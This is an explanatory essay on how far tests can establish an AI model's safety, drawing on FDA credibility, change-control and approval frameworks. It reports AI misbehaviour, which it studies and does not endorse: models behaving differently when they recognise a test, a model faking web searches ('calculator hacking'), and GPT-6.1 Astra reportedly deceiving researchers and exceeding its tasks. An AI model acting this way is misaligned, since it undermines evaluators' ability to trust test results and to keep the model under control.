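Tests are most reliable for errors a system can't avoid, and least reliable for behaviour it could change, such as whether an agent respects a limit on its permissions. The distinction isn't perfect, because a model might check its arithmetic more carefully in a test and so make more errors in use than the test suggests. But a sponsor whose main worry is inaccuracy can still learn a great deal from a well-designed test.

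In some studies, recognition was also too rare to explain the results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. Removing those cases barely changed the difference under study. Any evaluator can make this check with little effort. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few remarks about being tested, but warns that models probably sometimes recognise a test without writing it down.

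The same limitation applies to the reassuring results in general, which rely mainly on what models write in their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Tests built from real use

The most developed remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The real conversations it mislabelled came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

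This method also produces forecasts that anyone with access to the data can check after release. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays almost always predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

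The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences. Across all 20 categories, though, the replays did no better on the study's main statistical measure than a forecast that every rate would stay the same.

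Replays are weaker evidence about rare harm. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. The public health chatbot in the earlier example seriously harmed one user in 100,000, which would fall below that threshold. The sample also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data. A replay of past conversations also can't include uses that people think of only once they have the new model.

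For agents, the tester also has to recreate the files and services that the agent uses. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate these for coding tasks by OpenAI staff. At first, a model comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original code and records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. The card still lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results.

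Outsiders can seldom do this work because user conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't access this kind of evidence. Williams and colleagues therefore replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to roughly check a developer's figures, but would learn little from it about recent uses.

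### Examining the model's internals

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can look for signs that the model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention this, then suppress that recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic has begun to do this routinely. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring unspoken recognition and on inhibiting it.

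The best evidence that suppression can work comes from a model built for the purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could confirm this because they had trained the difference into the model. For a commercial model, nobody knows in advance how it would behave if it did not recognise the test.

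*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this difficulty is hard to avoid. A probe for test recognition is useful only if it also works in deployment, and an evaluator needs deployment data to establish that. Internal evidence can therefore expose a problem, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, but it is much weaker as proof that there is none.

### Observation after release

With records of real use, assessors don't have to infer from tests how a system behaves in use. These records can also improve later tests. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in long-running agents and found that better performance on them led to safer behaviour in production.

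Relying on observation means people may be harmed before anyone has enough data. It also only partly solves the original problem, since a system could behave well only where its actions seem likely to be logged. OpenAI found reasoning about oversight or grading in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, so such reasoning is rare at present, at least in what the model writes down. How to keep such records and when to act on them is part of the wider question of monitoring after release.

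### What a credibility plan would have to list

If a system may recognise tests, the plan in step 4 of FDA's draft guidance on AI for drugs would need to state the assumption that the system behaves the same in tests as in use, and cite the evidence for it.

| Evidence | Strength today | What the plan should state |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of real use | Good for common misbehaviour, weak for rare harm and new uses | Whose use the data cover, what they exclude, how often a detector labels replays and real use as tests, and how accurate earlier forecasts were |
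| Internal examination | Useful for exposing a problem, weak as proof of safety | Which internal signals the evaluator suppressed and how the failure rate changed |
| Observation after release | Direct, but too late for the first people harmed | What the company records and which failure rate would make it withdraw the system |

The plan should also separate the claims that depend on the assumption from those that mostly don't. For the agent that manages a hospital pharmacy's orders, an ordinary test could support the claim that it calculates quantities correctly. The claim that it asks a pharmacist before exceeding its limits needs the additional evidence, because the agent could behave differently when it recognises a test.

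Suppose the agent passes 3,000 tests of the second claim without a failure. The evaluator then suppresses the internal signal for test recognition, repeats the tests and finds 15 failures, a rate of 1 in 200. The first run alone would have supported an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator should also suppress an unrelated signal to see whether the intervention itself causes failures. If that run has no failures, a cautious reviewer would use the higher rate until replays or real use provided a better figure.

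The hospital may not be able to get any of this evidence, because the developer controls both the user data and the model's internals. In that case, the hospital could treat the second claim as unsupported and rely on limits that ordinary software enforces.

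## Keeping the evidence valid when the model changes

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. This causes no trouble for many drug submissions, because FDA typically assesses locked data that a model produced at one point in time. The Drug A model, for example, would sort the participants of one trial and then no longer be needed. But when a company relies on a model for years, the model or its environment will change, and the company then has to work out which of its old results still hold.

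### Life cycle maintenance

In its draft on AI for drugs, FDA uses the term "life cycle maintenance" for the planned work of keeping a model fit for its context of use. Its main example is manufacturing, where a camera like the one for Drug B might inspect vials for a decade. Engineers may retrain the model on new images, and some models adapt without human intervention. Performance can also fall while the model stays the same, for instance if the manufacturer switches to slightly darker glass.

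FDA therefore wants the manufacturer to keep measuring performance, with closer oversight when the model risk is higher. The manufacturer's plan should state what will be measured, how often, and which results trigger a retest. The manufacturer keeps the plan in the factory's quality system, where FDA can review it, and puts a summary in the marketing application. After a change, the manufacturer may have to repeat some steps of the credibility assessment plan, and it should report any change that affects the model's performance.

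FDA gives no example of a trigger, but Drug B can be used to illustrate one. The manufacturer already measures a sample of vials, say 50 from each batch. Suppose the camera misjudges one vial in 1,000 when it works well, and the manufacturer retests the camera if it disagrees with the measurements three or more times in ten batches. This trigger would cause false alarms in about 1.4% of ten-batch periods. If the error rate rose to one in 100, the trigger would detect the change within ten batches about 88% of the time.

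However, nearly all of those 500 vials would be correctly filled, so a camera that no longer detected underfilled vials could still match almost every measurement. The manufacturer should therefore also test it with some deliberately underfilled vials.

Sponsors can settle some of these matters with FDA in advance through "established conditions", the details of an approved application that a sponsor may not change without notifying FDA. A sponsor can propose such conditions for its model and a plan for managing changes to them. For the camera, they might include the smallest volume error it must detect but not the brand of lamp. FDA can then agree which changes the sponsor may make without submitting them first.

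### Change control plans for devices

FDA's rules for medical devices are also designed for stable products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission when the device needs to change.

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get permission in advance for changes it plans to make. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. Under a 2022 law, a maker that follows its authorised plan doesn't need a new submission for each change.

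The law also guards against a gradual decline in standards. Many devices reach the US market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, FDA compares the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

Caption Guidance, which FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first devices with such a plan. The software uses AI to guide users as they move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart, and the plan covered future changes to the software.

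*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers who counted them could not identify the barriers. One may be timing, since Crowell & Moring notes that the plan must be part of the initial marketing submission, when a company may not yet know what it will want to change.

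### When the supplier updates the model

A company that builds on another company's foundation model can't plan every change, because the supplier makes some of them. In the earlier example of a drug company that sorts side-effect reports, the safety case assumed that the company would keep the same version of the language model. Once the supplier replaces that version, only some of the evidence remains valid.

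| Evidence in the safety case | After the update | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test on 410 past urgent reports | Describes only the old version | Test the new version, partly on newer reports |
| Tests with instructions hidden in reports | Describe only the old version | Repeat the attacks and try new ones |
| Supplier's account of the training data | May be out of date | Ask for a new one, and check whether the test reports are now in the training data |
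| Records of how quickly staff read urgent reports | Valid if the urgent queue stays about the same size | Compare the size of the queue before and after |
| Fixed rule for words such as "died" | Still valid, because ordinary software applies it | Check that the rule still runs |

An update can invalidate the case even if the new model is better at recognising urgent reports. Suppose the new version marks 400 reports a week as urgent instead of 300. It might miss fewer urgent reports, but staff can read only 300 from that queue each week. The backlog would grow by 100 reports a week, and urgent reports would soon wait too long.

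The company may not know when the supplier changes the model. It can ask for a contract that guarantees notice and lets it stay on a fixed version. It can also run the same stored reports through the model every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Innolitics proposed a nightly test of this kind to FDA in October 2024 to detect unannounced model changes by a cloud supplier. If an update changed 1% of the answers, a test on 200 reports would detect at least one change about 87% of the time. But language models can also give different answers from one run to the next, so the company first has to measure how much the answers vary without an update.

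The company that sells or uses the finished product generally has to do the retesting. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper places this responsibility on device makers, even when they know little about the underlying model. Vaidya reports that health care provider groups agree, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, but "that's not always happening."

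### Running the original tests again

According to Arnold & Porter, FDA's paper distinguishes three sources of change: updates by the device maker, the gradual evolution of a model, and updates by the foundation-model developer. FDA is considering controls ranging from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. It also asks how makers should detect and respond to supplier updates. Covington reports that possible answers include contracts and technical controls.

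The paper's main idea for retesting is to use the pre-release competency assessment as a baseline. As Hall Render describes it, a maker would test the same capabilities in the changed device and look for any effect on safety or effectiveness. A fixed baseline matters because small losses can add up. If a maker compared each version only with the previous one and tolerated a drop of half a percentage point each time, performance could fall by three points over six updates without any single comparison failing.

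A change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance. The maker could instead specify the tests, and any new version that passed them could replace the old one. Innolitics similarly describes change control plans as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved."

Tests approved in advance may miss a new version's faults because the makers designed them around those of an older model. The new version might obey hidden instructions more readily, or recognise the benchmark and behave better during it. The sorting company could reduce this risk by running both versions on a week's new reports and having staff read those where the versions disagree. If the versions disagreed on 3% of 2,000 reports, staff would have to read only 60. They would find many of the mistakes that only the new version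 makes, but not those that both versions make.

Retesting only after known updates can also miss a drop in performance. Lenz notes that FDA's quality rules require new verification when a company changes the design, while a generative AI device may get worse without a distinct change. FDA is therefore considering regular benchmarking, clinician reviews of a sample of real conversations, and monitoring for declining performance. It also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate those agents too.

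### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after release.

The best argument for this exchange is that studies usually miss rare failures. A study of 3,000 consultations has about a 3% chance of including a failure that happens once in 100,000. A device with 10,000 consultations a day would produce such a failure about every ten days. Innolitics adds that a study before release covers one version and one test population, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The consultancy would like to shift from about 90% of the effort before release and 10% after it to a much larger share for monitoring.

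Experience with other devices supports part of this argument. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices* reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, and that the recalled devices had no consistent characteristics. FDA reviews high-risk devices most strictly, so even strict review before release misses many problems. This is a reason to add monitoring, but it doesn't show that companies could safely do less testing.

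In November 2024, FDA's digital health advisers considered monitoring particularly important when little is known about the foundation model. A device maker in that position may have no way to get better evidence before release, but it also has less basis for predicting how badly the device could fail.

The main objection is that monitoring finds a harmful fault only after it has harmed someone. Suppose clinicians read a random 200 of the device's 10,000 daily consultations, or 2%. By the time they read one that harmed someone, 50 people would have been harmed on average. This average doesn't depend on how often the device fails, because a rarer fault harms people more slowly but takes longer to find.

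A gradual release helps only if reviewers read a larger share of the consultations. If the maker limited the device to 1,000 consultations a day and clinicians still read 200, they would find the first harmful one after an average of five people had been harmed, rather than 50.

Even these figures depend on clinicians recognising the harm, which may not be visible in the conversation. A doctor who treats the patient a week later may not know that the patient asked a chatbot. Many incidents would then go unreported. Owens considers current monitoring standards too loose.

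A device may also be hard to withdraw once people depend on it. A hospital that adopts a triage chatbot may reassign the nurses who used to answer the phone, and it can return to an earlier version only if the supplier still runs it. Regulators can demand withdrawal, but this could leave patients without a service.

The exchange also depends on companies doing what they agreed to do. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting, while industry groups opposed universal requirements after release. FDA could make monitoring a condition of authorisation, an option mentioned in its slides on generative AI. Lenz thinks the proposed controls after release may need new legal authority. Lenz also says that FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make this kind of trade in practice, although earlier guidance allowed for it.

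The exchange makes most sense when errors are minor, quick to appear and easy to reverse. It might suit an app that suggests creams for mild rashes, but it would not suit one that decides whether chest pain can wait until morning, because the first error detected through monitoring could already have killed a patient.

### Downloadable weights

Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace a faulty version for all its users at once. If a developer instead publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download, it can later remove the download and publish a corrected version, but it can't recall existing copies or make anyone install the correction. Those copies can last indefinitely, unlike a faulty batch of medicine, which eventually expires.

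Downloadable weights have an advantage for a company that builds products. The sorting company could store one version and use it for years, so no supplier could change the model without its knowledge. Its test results would stay valid for as long as the incoming reports stayed similar to those used in testing. If the company found a fault, it could still withdraw its own product.

The developer usually can't see what other people do with their copies of the model, so it can't offer monitoring to make up for weaker evidence before release. Its evidence can also become invalid even if the released weights stay the same. A test might show that a model can't help with a certain cyberattack, but a year later somebody could retrain a copy or connect it to better tools, and the result would no longer hold.

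A developer could reduce the risk by first offering the model only through its own service and publishing the weights after some months of observation. This would reveal many ordinary faults while the developer could still correct them. But users of the service can't change the weights, so before publication the developer would also need testers who try to retrain the model for harmful purposes. The evidence about severe misuse has to be strong enough before publication, because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards.

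### How quickly models are replaced

Developers replace leading models faster than regulators and reviewers usually work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. It then published system cards for Claude Mythos Preview in April and Claude Sonnet 5 in June. These models belong to different product lines from Opus, so neither directly replaced Opus 4.6, but each gave customers another reason to consider switching.

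FDA doesn't say how long its seven steps should take, and this will vary greatly with the model risk. For comparison, its target for deciding on the most common type of device submission is 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. A maker that applied with a device built on Opus 4.5 on the day that model came out could have received an on-time decision after the next model had been released. Outside review of safety cases can be slower. The review of Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in 2026, after Google had released Gemini 3 in November 2025.

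Evidence about an earlier version of a model can remain useful after a new release, since the supplier may keep that version available. A company that switches to the new version doesn't have to start again, because the question of interest and the context of use can stay the same. The model risk can too, if the model's role doesn't change. A computer can rerun stored tests in hours, but collecting new cases, having experts grade them and testing how people work with the new version can take weeks or months.

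For a product maker, the supplier's notice period matters more than the time between releases. If a supplier retires a model version with 60 days' notice and the maker needs 90 days to retest its product, the maker must either suspend the product for 30 days or run it on a model it has not finished testing. It can avoid this by negotiating longer notice before it builds the product, or by keeping a tested model from another supplier in reserve.

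## Who decides that the evidence is enough

A company that runs short of time to retest its product may be tempted to declare the testing finished. Drug sponsors face the same temptation, but FDA can disagree, and they can't sell a medicine without its approval. Developers of general-purpose AI could adopt the medicines method's ratings and plans fairly easily, but it is less clear who would reject a bad rating.

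### The power to refuse

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, defines approval regulation as a system in which a company can't legally sell a product until a regulator approves it, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States adopted this system for medicines after a company sold a new liquid form of a common drug for strep throat in 1937, having checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. From 1938, companies had to give FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and FDA had 60 days to reject the drug. In 1962, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and began to require evidence that drugs work.

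The burden of proof therefore lies with the sponsor, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. If a study leaves FDA unsure whether a drug damages the liver, the drug stays off the market until the sponsor finds out. If companies could sell first, FDA would have to prove the damage before removing the drug, and patients would take it in the meantime. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, adds that the burden of proof gives companies a reason to explain new technology to FDA.

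FDA's power over an AI model is indirect, because it approves the medicine or the trial, not the model. If it found the Drug A model inadequate, it could object to sending participants home, but the sponsor could still run the trial by keeping everyone in hospital.

This power is also strongest before a product goes on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that FDA's ability to act and its record of doing so are both significantly weaker afterwards. This is another reason to be cautious about accepting weaker evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring.

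### Settling the rating before the test

Sponsors can discuss the model risk and the credibility assessment plan with FDA at a formal meeting, such as the one companies request before applying to test a new drug in people. FDA has separate programmes for questions about trial design and manufacturing. It also has a programme for discussing AI that monitors side effects, but doesn't use it to advise on compliance.

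Besides saving money, early meetings stop the results from influencing the rating. Suppose the Drug A sponsor tests its model first and finds that it misses 5% of high-risk participants. In the earlier calculation, the model could miss no more than 2% if it decided alone, or 10% if a nurse caught most of its errors. The sponsor would have a strong reason to argue that the nurse catches most of them, and might sincerely believe it. If the sponsor had agreed on the rating with FDA before testing, it would have to accept the result.

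### Why sponsors may rate too low

A lower rating reduces the amount of testing required and makes a mediocre model more likely to pass. A model that misses 5% of high-risk people has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing the test for the 2% limit, which requires it to identify about 150 such people without a miss. It has a 21% chance of passing the test for the 10% limit, which requires about 30.

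The sponsor can understate influence by exaggerating how strong a check the nurse provides, or understate consequence by arguing that patients could easily get treatment at home. Both ratings involve judgement, so the sponsor can do either without telling an outright lie.

Whether this pays depends on the chance that FDA objects. Suppose the lower rating saves the sponsor 2,400 patient records at $500 each, or $1.2 million. If FDA rejects the rating after the test, the sponsor loses the saving and also suffers a three-month delay that costs $6 million. With *q* as the chance of rejection, understating the risk pays on average if:

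*1.2 × (1 − q) > 6 × q, so q < 1/6*

A sponsor is better off financially rating its model honestly if it expects FDA to object more than one time in six. It has much less to lose by proposing a low rating at an early meeting, so reviewers should expect some ratings to be too low at that stage. But the sponsor will probably need FDA's approval for other products, which the AI Now Institute considers a powerful deterrent to negligence. FDA can also inspect a company's records and, in some cases, its internal emails.

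FDA's incentives may lead it to rate the risk of some models too high and delay useful treatments. The public blames the agency when an approved drug kills people, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify.

### Developers as their own assessors

OpenAI rates its models under its own Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the framework requires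 stronger safeguards at that level. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the same month that *Path to Astra* appeared.

A developer may therefore give its own model a very high rating. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided that they were strong enough. A drug sponsor does much of this work too, but it can't make the final decision alone.

In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised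 behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

This is good evidence that self-assessment can stop a release, since OpenAI held back what was expected to be a major improvement. But these reports don't explain what the bar was, such as how often a model may deceive researchers and still pass. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model.

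OpenAI's bar also doesn't apply to its competitors, so a rival could release a model that behaved just as badly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal to require all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to others. OpenAI leaves open where the first threshold should be and how to pass the check. A sponsor would settle questions like these with FDA before testing.

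Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity gives developers some reason to be careful, but a company can't pay for damage beyond what it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least 90% of the loss.

### Outside checks and legal duties

Outsiders do some of the checking. For instance, METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, though OpenAI could redact METR's report. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate". If each company decides when testing is appropriate, a company with a doubtful model has the most reason to decide against it.

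Developers have some legal duties. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

The US government came closer to an approval process in June 2026. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. This at least lets someone consider who will use the model, but a one-off request gives other developers no criteria for planning their tests.

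Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* says that AI companies have already violated voluntary commitments, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies."

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Several authors have asked whether governments should approve AI models the way they approve medicines. *Certified Safe* has one of the most detailed plans, based on how US regulators certify new types of aircraft. The plan would cover models whose training computation exceeds a high threshold.

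1. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates what it will be able to do and shows that its security measures work. The regulator then authorises the training.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
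4. If the model passes, the regulator states how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

In the second step, as in an early meeting with FDA, the two sides settle what counts as enough evidence before anyone knows the result. But *Certified Safe* includes writing a complete list of requirements, and finding reliable experiments for each, among its five main challenges. The plan gives somebody the power to decide without solving the technical problem of what the decision should be based on.

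Medicines regulators can usually answer a narrower question, which the AI Now Institute describes as whether a drug works when measured against an agreed endpoint, such as fewer heart attacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives an invented example of medical software that guides a robotic arm to take blood. Its developer tests it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites and aims for 98% accuracy, which allows at most 15 failures among the 750 patients. A regulator can check that number. Developers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough for a regulator to test easily.

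The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute disagree about where approval would work best. Ada Lovelace wants foundation models to need approval before they reach the market, with a second approval for some high-risk uses. It argues that regulators should step in once they can identify a risk but before it spreads. A fault in a foundation model can spread to every product built on it. AI Now takes no position on creating a new agency. It thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a foundation model might cause. For foundation models, it suggests learning from financial regulation and requiring at least clear documentation.

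Each institute seems right about a different kind of harm. A regulator could assess whether a foundation model helps with biological weapons by examining the model itself, but could assess advice about chest pain only in a finished product.

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell were more sceptical in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that approval regulation would fit frontier AI poorly if regulators applied it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. They recommended learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

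### Later objections and replies

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft assumes that models improve mainly through larger training runs, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. If so, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold that *Certified Safe* uses to decide which models need approval.

Speed is another difficulty. FDA takes six to ten months to review a new drug application, according to *Certified Safe*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers update their models almost weekly, which would mean about 26 to 43 updates during one drug review. It therefore considers regulating the company, including its research and safety practices, instead of each model. This would avoid a new review for every update, but a company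 with good practices can still build a bad model, as GPT-6.1 Astra seems to show.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing regulation in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment such as a safety case, and eventually might need approval for particular runs. A regulator could gain experience this way before it had to refuse any runs.

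A US regulator would also need legal authority. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be constitutional and would require developers to make a safety case before they begin development. The AI Now Institute is less certain, because recent Supreme Court decisions may limit what agencies can do and companies could bring free-speech challenges. Existing law may not suit AI even in medicine. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves.

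| Proposal | What would need approval | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Models above a threshold of computation | Before training and again before release |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Foundation models, and some high-risk uses | Before they reach the market |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Particular training runs, and only in a later stage | Before training |

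A clinical trial to support approval can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that similar costs for AI could leave the market to a few large companies. It suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users. This might work for risks such as bad medical advice, where fewer users mean less total harm, but not for help with weapons, where one user may be enough to cause serious harm.

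### FDA's own limits

The case for modelling an AI regulator on FDA also depends on how well FDA works. It had about 18,000 staff in 2022 and a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, around half of it from fees paid by the companies it oversees. AI Now Institute warns that this gives industry leverage, because FDA regularly has to account for its budget to those companies. FDA also depends on industry for expertise. Ada Lovelace Institute reports that around a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. AI expertise is even more concentrated in a few companies, so a new AI regulator would probably find it harder to be independent.

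By late July 2026, FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). Tala Fakhouri, whom FDA's draft on AI for drugs names as a contact, said it was unclear who led the agency's wider AI work. In September, FDA appointed permanent heads of its drug and biologics centres and a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. But RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that in October some staff still feared more layoffs after the mass firings of 2025.

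Turnover matters more when the rules are non-binding and the ratings depend on judgement. A sponsor that agreed a medium rating with one team could face a different team two years later. Policies can change too. In July, FDA's acting head retreated from policies that the previous commissioner had issued in journal articles, according to the RAPS article *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

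FDA is also using general-purpose AI to speed up its own work. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a language model that writes and summarises reports for staff, and FDA's plans to use AI agents to support premarket reviews. If Elsa left a failed test out of a summary, a busy reviewer might never see it. FDA therefore has reason to rate the model risk of its own tool, as it asks sponsors to do with theirs.

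It is also hard to tell how good FDA's judgements about models are. The draft on AI for drugs cites no data on whether earlier ratings matched the harm models later caused, or on how often accepted models were wrong. Such data would help reviewers decide how much evidence to require. If FDA had accepted 100 models on the claim that each was wrong in no more than 1% of cases, and later records showed that 30 of them exceeded that rate, reviewers would know they had accepted weak evidence. If none had exceeded it, reviewers might be asking for too much. But sponsors may keep some credibility reports until an inspector asks for them, so FDA may not have all the records it would need.

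### Grading without a regulator

A sceptic would say that the grading method is of little use if nobody can reject a rating. A developer that rates its own model has the same reasons as a drug sponsor to understate its risk, but is much less likely to face an objection before release. It could also change the rating after seeing the results. Worse, the paperwork might make a weak decision look rigorous, and customers might trust the model more than they would have without that paperwork.

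The method is also worth adopting now. ASME's standard was voluntary from the start, and engineers still found it useful for deciding which tests to run. The AI Now Institute thinks documentation like FDA's would be a large improvement for AI even without other changes, because it would make companies examine their own work and give authorities something to use in later enforcement. Medicines also have checks besides FDA, since doctors can decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it. A hospital considering a triage chatbot could likewise ask for the developer's ratings and test results and refuse to buy it if they were poor, but someone who asks a free chatbot about chest pain can't do this.

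The method seems worth adopting without an approving body if the developer publishes its ratings and acceptance criteria before testing, and lets an outside assessor see the results and publish any disagreement. A developer could still release a model on weak evidence, but it would be harder to do so unnoticed, because a developer that rated its chatbot's influence on medical decisions as low would have to explain why in writing, and a customer or a court could later read the explanation.
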